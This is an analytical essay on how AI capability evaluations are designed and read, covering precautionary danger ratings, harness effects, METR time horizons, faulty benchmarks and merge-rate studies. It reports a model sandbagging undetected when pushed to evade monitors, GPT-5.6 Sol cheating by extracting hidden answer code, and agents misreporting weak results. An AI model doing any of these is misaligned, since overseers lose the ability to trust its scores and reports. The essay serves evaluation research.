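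Most of this research concerns how models choose to behave, where awareness makes them look safer. In capability tests, the corresponding worry is that a model deliberately does badly, which evaluators call sandbagging. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms when nobody asks it to, but it means OpenAI can't rely on the model's written reasoning to find out whether it does.

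### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

AI laboratories have built the lower-bound view into their safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, each requiring safeguards, with stronger ones for Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent met its definition of High. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, the agent scored above a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile (63%) but below the 80% that experts reached by consensus. On finding errors in laboratory procedures, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. OpenAI reasoned that its previous models had already been close to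 the threshold and that several small improvements could carry a model across it. This is a sensible precaution, since a laboratory that waited for one large jump could miss a threshold crossed gradually.

OpenAI doesn't always assign the higher level when it is in doubt. It described both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, two models for programming, as very capable in cybersecurity but below High. In February 2026 it treated their successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in that field, although it again had no definitive evidence and said only that it could not rule the capability out. Irregular, a security company that tested the model, reported in *Model Evaluation* that the model did well on narrow tasks but completed none of the scenarios in a test called CyScenarioBench.

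To reach the much more demanding Critical level, a model must find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets from only a general goal. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It tightened security and paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet the stricter requirements.

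By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. While working on it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI then designated Astra Critical.

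"Cannot rule out" had meant that OpenAI couldn't prove the capability was absent, whereas the September designation was based on what the model had succeeded in doing. The expert tests are much better evidence than the perfect benchmark score, because a model can't have memorised the solution to a flaw that nobody knew about. Still, readers have to take OpenAI's word that results on a browser, an operating system and the new test set are enough to show that the model can attack "many" critical systems.

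### Anthropic's two biological and chemical thresholds

Anthropic applies different standards of proof to two thresholds: CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for help with new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross CB-2, a judgement it called much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same two judgements for Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic also used the cautious wording on its page for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it released with the protections used for Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities".

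For CB-1, Anthropic acts without claiming to have proved the capability. This continues a practice from 2025, when its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 explained that the company couldn't rule out a dangerous level of help from Opus 4 and had applied stricter safeguards. For CB-2, Anthropic claims that the capability is absent, which is harder to establish.

The wording of a threshold also affects whether a model meets it. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 once described a model that helps moderately resourced teams backed by experts. The later version requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could plausibly meet the old description and not the new one. Anyone comparing Anthropic's CB-2 judgements over time needs to check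 which definition applied.

### Evidence that a capability is absent

To claim that a model lacks a capability, evaluators need a test that a capable model would probably have passed. The employer in the earlier example thought there was a 50% chance that the elicitation was weak, so a fail lowered her belief that the model was capable only from 0.30 to 0.19. If the testers had done enough work to reduce that chance to 10%, the same fail would have lowered her belief to 0.08.

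Evaluators could keep raising the budget until the score stopped rising, and try both long single attempts and many short ones. They could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, train it further on related tasks, and invite outside teams to try for a higher score. They should also check that the harness works by running it on easier tasks the model is known to manage. In one automated biology test of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic allowed a million tokens. Given what McFadyen and colleagues found on other difficult tasks, a low score at that budget would be much stronger evidence of a limit in the model's ability if Anthropic also showed that a larger budget made no difference.

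The number of attempts matters when even a rare success would be dangerous. It takes about 3,000 failures in a row to exclude a success rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence. Few testers can run that many trials on tasks that need expert graders, so testers who report that a system can't do a task should state the success rate they have excluded.

Evaluators can also test an ability that the dangerous task requires. If a model can't plan over many steps, it can't carry out a long attack by itself, however well it writes pieces of code. Irregular's result was good evidence of this kind about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it didn't settle the High rating, because a model can help criminals with narrow parts of an attack while they do the planning.

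Comparing a model with a stronger one takes less work. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research because it was weaker than Mythos 5 on every automated test. This reasoning holds if Mythos 5 is itself below the threshold, the tests cover the relevant skills and the testers took equal care with both models. It also helps to know why a model is weaker. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes that model's weaker performance in dangerous fields partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid relevant training. An outsider who can train the model further might reverse the effect of that decision.

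### Belief and precaution

Taken literally, the lower-bound view means that a pass can raise a reader's estimate but a fail can never lower it. This violates Bayes' rule, under which the gains and losses in belief that a reader expects must cancel out. When the employer suspects weak elicitation, she expects a pass with probability 0.22, and it would raise her belief to 0.68. If she planned to stay at 0.30 after a fail, her expected belief after the test would be 0.38, so she would have no reason to wait for the test before raising her estimate. Repeated testing makes the error worse. An incapable model with a 10% chance of passing each test has a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten, and a reader who ignores the failures will probably end up believing the model has an ability it lacks.

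Failures should therefore always count, though sometimes only a little. Safety evaluators can accept this and still defend acting on a small probability. Let c be the cost of safeguards and L the loss they would prevent if the model has the capability. Ignoring other effects, the safeguards are worth having when

$$pL>c,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{c}{L}$$

If the loss is 50 times the cost of safeguards, a laboratory should use them at any probability above 2%. A careful test that lowers its estimate from 30% to 8% should change its belief a great deal, but the laboratory should keep its safeguards because 8% is still above the threshold. If the loss is only five times the cost, the threshold is 20%, and even the weaker test, which lowers the estimate to 19%, is enough to justify dropping the safeguards.

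Defenders give this reply to complaints about false alarms. In Fortune (2025), a member of the team behind ChatGPT agent's safeguards admitted that nobody could say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but called releasing it without comprehensive safeguards "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, praised the decision to act without definitive evidence. A laboratory that acts on an 8% chance that a model is dangerous should expect to be wrong about eleven times in twelve, and these false alarms wouldn't show that it had misjudged the odds.

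False alarms also cause harm. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors pass suspicious requests to a less capable model, which OpenAI expected to affect a very small share of traffic. For Astra, OpenAI expected more friction than it wanted in the long run, and warned that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and some tasks not directly related to security. Blocking a defender can leave a flaw open for a criminal to use, so caution in cybersecurity can cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent. This raises c and lowers the net value of L, so a laboratory can't assume that the stricter choice is always safer.

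Outsiders also mistake precautionary ratings for beliefs about capability. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model that "hits" High for cybersecurity, although the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) then reported that OpenAI believed the model was good enough to enable real harm. A forecaster who treats that rating as a measured capability will date the capability's arrival too early. Laboratories could prevent this by publishing their probability that the model has the capability, along with the probability at which they apply safeguards.

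## How much the design of a test changes its result

Supporters of the fourth view think that people misread ordinary test scores as easily as precautionary ratings. They argue that forecasters should not rely on a score until they know what the test measures, which software ran it, how the testers counted successes and whether the questions were sound. Some of these details change results as much as a year or more of AI progress.

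### What a score assumes

Most benchmarks report the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Jo and Wilson point out that this practice follows classical test theory, which psychologists developed for testing people. The theory treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

$$\phi=\theta+\varepsilon$$

If the errors are random, they cancel out over many questions, and the average approaches the true score. Jo and Wilson argue that language models' errors are often systematic. A model may fail a question because of its phrasing, because of the settings that control how it picks words, or because of something earlier in the conversation. For question i they therefore write

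$$\phi_i=\theta_i+s(x_i)+r(h)+g(c)+\varepsilon_i$$

where s, r and g are the effects of phrasing, settings and context. More questions won't remove these effects. A benchmark usually phrases each question in only one way, and the same people write most of them, so a model that copes badly with their style will score too low throughout.

Averaging also assumes that capability is a single quantity. Suppose a test has ten questions on addition and ten that require both addition and subtraction. One model gets all the addition questions right and all the mixed ones wrong, while another gets half of each right. Both score 50%, so they are equal if capability means average performance. But if it means mastery of separate skills, the first model can add but can't subtract, while the second can probably do both but makes careless mistakes.

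Jo and Wilson tested seven open-source models on eight language and reasoning tasks, using several phrasings of each question, and analysed the answers under four theories of capability. One model was equally accurate on two tasks, but item response theory gave it a higher ability estimate on the task with harder questions. Two of the theories estimate separate skills. Under one, a model's poor film recommendations could be explained only by weak social reasoning. Under the other, they could also be explained by a lack of general knowledge, so social reasoning scores were much higher for the same answers.

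The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the fourth view needs. Average accuracy and item response theory ranked the models in mostly the same order, so a reader who only wanted to know which model was better would have lost little by ignoring the theory. A reader who wanted to know what a particular model could do would have received different answers depending on the method, but the disagreement about social reasoning came from a map of skills that Jo and Wilson drew up as an illustration.

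Developers often defend benchmarks as rough engineering tools that are useful as long as they track what the developers care about. Jo and Wilson accept this use but object when people reuse the scores to make claims about general progress. They want testers to publish a card that explains what a higher score means, which conditions they held fixed, and whether another theory would give the same result.

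Researchers can also compare theories of capability by how well they predict test results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* applied the statistical models psychologists use for human abilities to language models, and found that the "ability" they measured mostly reflected the language models' size. A version that treated size separately predicted results on benchmarks it had not been fitted to better than an alternative from computer science did.

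### Two harnesses on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, and a model scores well by finishing them in few moves compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's results with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise the record when it gets long.

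| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort in the standard one. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7%.

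OpenAI had explained the likely cause in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It said the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the score of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. In the table, Astra scored twice as high in the standard harness with no reasoning as with a little, perhaps because with reasoning off the harness had no private reasoning to throw away.

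The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 99.9% without naming a harness. News reports compared this with Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage did the same. Readers of those reports would have seen a gain of 92 points between the two models, when the gain in the standard harness was 55. In July, a reader who knew only Sol's 7.8% would have underestimated what Sol could do in OpenAI's own products, which use the two settings.

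ARC Prize now publishes both results because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it. The adapter shows how a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. Even under equal conditions, the standard harness may handicap some models more than others, because OpenAI trains its models to rely on reasoning that the harness discards.

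Harnesses matter in software tests too. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026, when Epoch AI improved its harness and raised its token limits for the benchmark. Epoch AI retested key models and removed the old results from its main graph. If the graph had combined old and new scores, gains from the changes to the test would have looked like improvements in the models.

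The computers that run a test can change its result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that scores shifted by several points, sometimes more than the gap between the leading models. Scores for open models are especially prone to this because many companies host them. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* notes that the model GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond with some hosts and under 40% with others. Many of the lost points came from cut-off answers and refused connections, which Epoch AI counted as wrong in this experiment. These faults were worse for newer models, so the earliest independent scores of an open model will tend to understate its ability.

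### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts.

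| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the rate METR has measured since 2023. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure probably understates Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

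A reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would have concluded that Sol was "roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6", as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts it, while one who saw only the 270-hour figure would have thought that AI had passed a working month of 167 hours. METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. This is a reasonable way to handle a failed measurement, but because the judgement rests partly on the trend, a forecaster can't cite it as new evidence for the trend.

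### How the curve is fitted

METR's results also depend on choices it makes after the test is over. Until March 2026 its program chose each model's horizon h and slope β to maximise, in effect,

$$10\sum_t w_t\big[S_t\log p_t+(1-S_t)\log(1-p_t)\big]-\beta^2$$

Here S is the share of attempts that succeeded on task t, p is the share that the curve predicts and w is the task's weight. The sum is higher when the curve fits the results closely. The term −β², which METR had included by mistake, penalised steep curves and so made every curve too flat. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak models, which fail most tasks. Removing the term cut the latest horizons by up to 20%. A reader who missed the correction would therefore have thought the newest models were better, and progress slightly faster, than METR's data implied.

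METR then tried other reasonable curves. For recent models, these curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The curve that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used the same slope for every model. METR's headline figures may therefore overstate the length of tasks that current models can complete half the time and understate the length they can complete 80% of the time.

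Errors in the human times probably also inflate the measured horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose recorded times are too long. Correcting for this might cut the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any cut from 0% to 60%.

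A few tasks can change the result as much as the choice of curve does. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and removing them cuts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over seven. Almost all of the drop comes from a few tasks in which an agent has to optimise a program or a model. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at four of these on 86% to 100% of attempts, while its predecessor succeeded on no more than half of its attempts at any of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects the noise in a small set of tasks. Nearly all of these alternative estimates fall within METR's published intervals, so the readers most at risk of being misled are those who quote "12 hours" without the interval. In a January note for METR, one of the main contributors to the time-horizon work warned that many people overstate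 how precise the measurements are.

### Faulty questions

In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. A programmer who fixed every bug properly without having seen the tests might therefore score only about 84%. The best reported scores had just passed 80%, so a model that hadn't seen the tests might have had only about 4 points left to gain, not the 20 that a reader unaware of the faults would have assumed.

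SWE-bench Pro, the intended replacement, has similar faults. Automated checks by OpenAI flagged 27.4% of its tasks as broken, and human reviewers flagged 34.1%. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. Most types of fault make correct work fail, for example when a hidden test demands something that the instructions never mentioned. If all the broken tasks were of this kind, a model that scored 56% would be solving 80% of the sound ones. But some tasks have tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes, which raises scores.

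*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, where an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. In some of the faulty tasks, the answer marked correct contradicted the airline policy the agent had to follow. The usual score is the share of tasks that an agent completes five times out of five. Across 13 models, this score averaged 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 without faults, which implies an average of 1.6% on the other 25.

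That doubling probably gives a one-sided picture of benchmark faults. Kirgis and colleagues developed their checks by looking at tasks that nearly every model failed, and OpenAI chose its 138 problems in a similar way. Auditors who start from failures will find faults that lower scores but tend to miss those that raise them. For example, the coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench because a badly configured test environment contained the project's future history, from which it copied the solutions.

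FrontierMath needed a larger repair. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The best score on the hardest tier was about 5% on the original version, when the tier launched in July 2025, and Astra has since scored 98% on the corrected version. The corrections explain little of that increase. Even if 42% of the original problems had been impossible to get right, 5% of the whole set would be only about 9% of the sound problems. Leaving the errors in would have misled readers more, because scores might have levelled off at 58% even for an AI that could solve every sound problem, and that would have looked like a limit of AI.

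### Linking two versions of a test

When testers repair or extend a benchmark, forecasters need to connect the old scores with the new ones. The standard method uses models that took both versions and fits a line through their paired results:

$$g(Y_{\text{new}})=\alpha+\beta\,g(Y_{\text{old}})+\varepsilon$$

For time horizons, g is the base-2 logarithm, so one unit is one doubling. If β is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor and doesn't change the growth rate. If β is above 1, the new version widens the differences between models, which makes progress look faster.

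*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) applied this method to METR's change of task set in January 2026. For seven models that METR had measured on both sets, the slope was 1.206 (interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling on the old tasks equals about 1.2 doublings on the new ones. This would shorten METR's old doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 137 (165/1.206), close to the 131 that METR reported.

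METR's new tasks lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, but raised GPT-5's by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, progress looks faster on the new tasks than on the old ones. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall, but also says they measure a slightly different quantity. Nobody can yet say which set is closer to the truth.

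The result of linking two tests also depends on the scale used for their scores. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope of the line relating the two sets of scores was 0.976 when he converted them to log-odds and 1.312 when he used plain percentages. In percentages, models near the top of MMLU have little room to differ, so MMLU-Pro seems to stretch the differences between them. Log-odds spread out scores near 100%, which largely removes this effect.

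Seven shared models are very few for such a fit. Costa calculates that with this many, a slope's difference from 1 can usually be detected only if it is at least about 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31. His method also treats the old horizons as exact, which usually makes a slope look smaller than it is.

### One programme behind most of the numbers

Costa tried to forecast AI capability from training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. He collected public records on 62 models up to August 2026 and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. METR had not measured any of the 35 open models in his sample, and 19 of the 27 closed ones had no public compute estimate, including every closed model from 2026. Forecasters who argue that progress will slow when compute growth slows therefore have very little public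 data on how horizons depend on compute. The gaps also follow company policy, so they aren't random. A forecaster who extrapolates horizons by release date doesn't need the missing figures, but can't use the trend to predict how a change in spending would affect horizons.

He also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record, or 73%, came from METR's time-horizon programme. All 52 could share a flaw, like the employer's tests from one question bank.

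The 73% probably overstates how much the field depends on METR. Costa worked alone and chose models and records for the forecast he hoped to make, which needed METR's horizons, and he says the sample is not a census. METR's total of 52 also seems to count 26 models twice, since Costa lists both a 50% and an 80% horizon for that many models, and METR reads both from one fitted curve. If each model counted once, METR's share would be 26 out of 45, or 58%. That is still high, and it does not weaken Costa's main recommendation that a dated forecast should state which version of a test it uses, how it links versions, and how many independent groups produced the data.

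### Who ran the test

Companies usually publish the first scores for their own models, so readers have reason to be suspicious of them. Epoch AI checked such scores on GPQA Diamond by comparing the published score with its own for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant.

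However, each model's score had a standard error of two to three points, so the smallest difference Epoch AI could detect was roughly four to six points. Seven of the scores came from the developers, and six of those were higher than Epoch AI's. The average excess was 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.0. The comparison therefore rules out large and widespread exaggeration on this test, but not a small bias. It also covers only one model per developer, and it omits Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic's figure was ten points higher than Epoch AI's.

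Agreement between developers' scores and independent ones on GPQA Diamond is only weak evidence that they would agree on other kinds of test. GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice and needs almost no harness, so developers have few choices they could make in their own favour. On SWE-bench Verified, they can also choose the tools, the prompts and sometimes the problems. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems because of infrastructure difficulties. Independent reruns also can't reveal contamination, because a model that had memorised the questions would score just as well when Epoch AI tested it as when its developer did.

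Independent testers can't always publish what they like. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says this review led to no changes in its conclusions or tone, and that it was free to publish anything that depended only on public information. But it warns that the public shouldn't rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight.

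### Reading agents' logs

METR could give three time horizons for Sol only because it had checked how Sol got its answers. If it had recorded only passes and fails, it would have reported a time horizon of over 270 hours. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should routinely read an agent's log, the record of its instructions, reasoning, actions and errors.

Test logs can show that a score is too high or too low. In some cybersecurity tests, agents scored too high because they found the answers in online blog posts. In METR's own tasks, a scoring bug caused a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Logs can also show differences between models with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored similarly on τ-Bench Airline, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often. That ratio is rough because the comparison used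 only 13 tasks, but the difference would matter to an airline choosing a model.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test exists to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and that a success that depends on a flaw in the test will disappear when someone fixes the flaw. This is their answer to people who object that an agent that finds a shortcut has shown its ability. The argument is convincing for Sol's extraction of hidden code, but less so for security tests, where finding an unguarded vulnerability may be the skill being tested.

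Logs are also long, and evaluators mostly read them with other language models, which can make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking a sample by hand. They add that recognising a behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the task, so a model that would fail as an agent may still read logs well. The bigger obstacle is that developers often keep logs private to protect trade secrets or prevent contamination, so outsiders usually have to trust whoever ran the test.

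### Levels and slopes

Forecasters who rely on trends argue that many of these flaws change the measured level of capability more than its growth rate, and several of the cases support them. Correcting METR's fitting mistake lengthens the doubling time between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 only from about 133 days to 138. In January, METR also replaced the software that runs its tests. It ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, and each model's time horizon was almost the same.

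The ARC-AGI-3 results also support the reply, as long as the models are compared in the same harness. Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol in the standard harness. With OpenAI's memory settings, it scored about 60 points higher (98.6% against 38.3%), although OpenAI tested Sol on the public games and ARC Prize tested Astra on private ones. The choice of harness changed both models' scores much more than it changed the gap between them.

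METR's change of tasks is a clear exception because it changed the slope of the trend. METR points out that the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it reused the old horizons for the three oldest models without retesting them, which accounts for part of that stability. Faulty questions can also distort a trend. They have little effect while models score 5%, but create a false plateau as models approach the highest score the faults allow.

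Cheating weakens the reply most, because it doesn't affect all models equally. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February. If cheating counts as failure, Sol's horizon in June was 11.3 hours, which suggests that progress had stopped. If it counts as success, horizons had doubled more than four times in about four months. Neither is plausible, and a forecaster who ignores Sol and uses the earlier trend will probably do better than one who accepts either figure.

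The reply therefore works well for growth over several years and badly for the latest models. Forecasts depend on both the growth rate and the latest model's horizon. If we start from Claude Opus 4.6 and use METR's old doubling time of 165 days instead of 131, the forecast date for a horizon of one working month moves back by about four months. If we start from Sol and use a doubling time of 131 days, the date is November 2027 if Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours and December 2026 if it is 71 hours. If it is 270 hours, the date has already passed.

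## How well a score predicts performance in use

Work that passes a test with sound questions and a fair harness may still not be good enough for the people who need it. Researchers can measure how often this happens by judging the same work both by the test's automatic rule and by the standard of someone who would have to use it.

### Code that passes its tests

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, covering 95 of the benchmark's bugs. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The 296 patches came from five models, the oldest a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written it.

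Maintainers' decisions to merge are partly subjective, so METR also resubmitted 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68 to account for this, and the adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores on average (standard error 2.7). After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

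METR's counts imply that the maintainers accepted about 38% of the passing AI patches. Dividing by 0.68 to account for good patches that maintainers reject raises this to 56%, but assumes that they never accept a bad patch. If they accepted one bad patch in ten, only 48% of the passing patches would be good.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the benchmark score on these bugs rose by almost ten points while the merge rate barely changed, because many patches that would have failed the tests before now passed but were poorly written. A reader who saw only the scores would have expected a larger gain in usefulness.

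METR made the review easier for the agents by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests. But the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after comments. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models are unable to write acceptable code.

METR's earlier comparison, *Research Update* (2025), used longer tasks from its trial of early-2025 tools. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged none mergeable as it stood. Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests, and four rejections are compatible with an acceptance rate as high as 53% among such attempts, so the result doesn't conflict with the 38% acceptance rate in the later comparison.

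All four passing patches lacked adequate tests, a flaw the 2026 maintainers would have overlooked. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair them, while the maintainers had averaged 78 minutes on the tasks, so a rejected patch can still save time. The repair estimates are rough because METR compared each patch with the human solution, which a developer wouldn't have in practice.

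Whether the gap is growing matters more to forecasters than its size. When METR computed time horizons from the SWE-bench data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes judged by the automatic tests and about 8 minutes judged by the maintainers' decisions. At the growth rate METR has measured since 2023, that difference equals nearly a year of progress. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that led the field when they came out. The data are good evidence that scores overstate usefulness, but very weak evidence about whether the gap is growing.

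### Tests built from paid work

Other researchers have built the user's standard into the test. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, professionals in 44 occupations turned their own work into tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's result with a human's without being told which was which. They rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human in 47.6% of comparisons. That figure is more than a year old, and OpenAI did not include GDPval in the results it published for GPT-6 Astra.

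*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who had already done them for clients. The projects include product design, animation and architecture, and half took the professional more than 11.5 hours. Trained evaluators judge whether the AI's result is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

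GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared at about the same time and both drew on real work, yet the top score on GDPval was 19 times that on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many Remote Labor Index projects require specialist design or video software. Neither score estimates the share of paid work that AI can do.

Both benchmarks also leave out much of what makes paid work difficult. GDPval's instructions contain all the necessary context, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that removing some of it made models do worse. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to people. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could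 do a whole job.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 succeeds on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The rise comes partly from better models and partly from the Center's improvements to the harness, which now gives agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticises their work before they submit it.

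The Center found that AI success rates did not fall as projects took people longer to complete. Current models can't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A forecaster therefore can't use METR's curve to estimate an agent's chance of completing a freelance project from the project's length.

### Research judged by the people who asked the question

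AI agents have beaten human experts at some research tasks with a fixed metric, such as training a small language model faster. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions without such a metric. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate credits for computing. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

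The agents reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but didn't help with the engineering. The authors still rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small experiments and then presented weak negative results as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers broke the conference's page limit, which alone would have led to rejection.

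If AI reviewers had judged the papers, the verdict would have depended on which reviewer Kirgis and colleagues used. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. A separate instance of the agent's own model, which was given only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in any round of revision. It also raised many of the objections the authors later made. But because both papers were poor, a reviewer that rejected everything would have matched the authors' verdict equally well.

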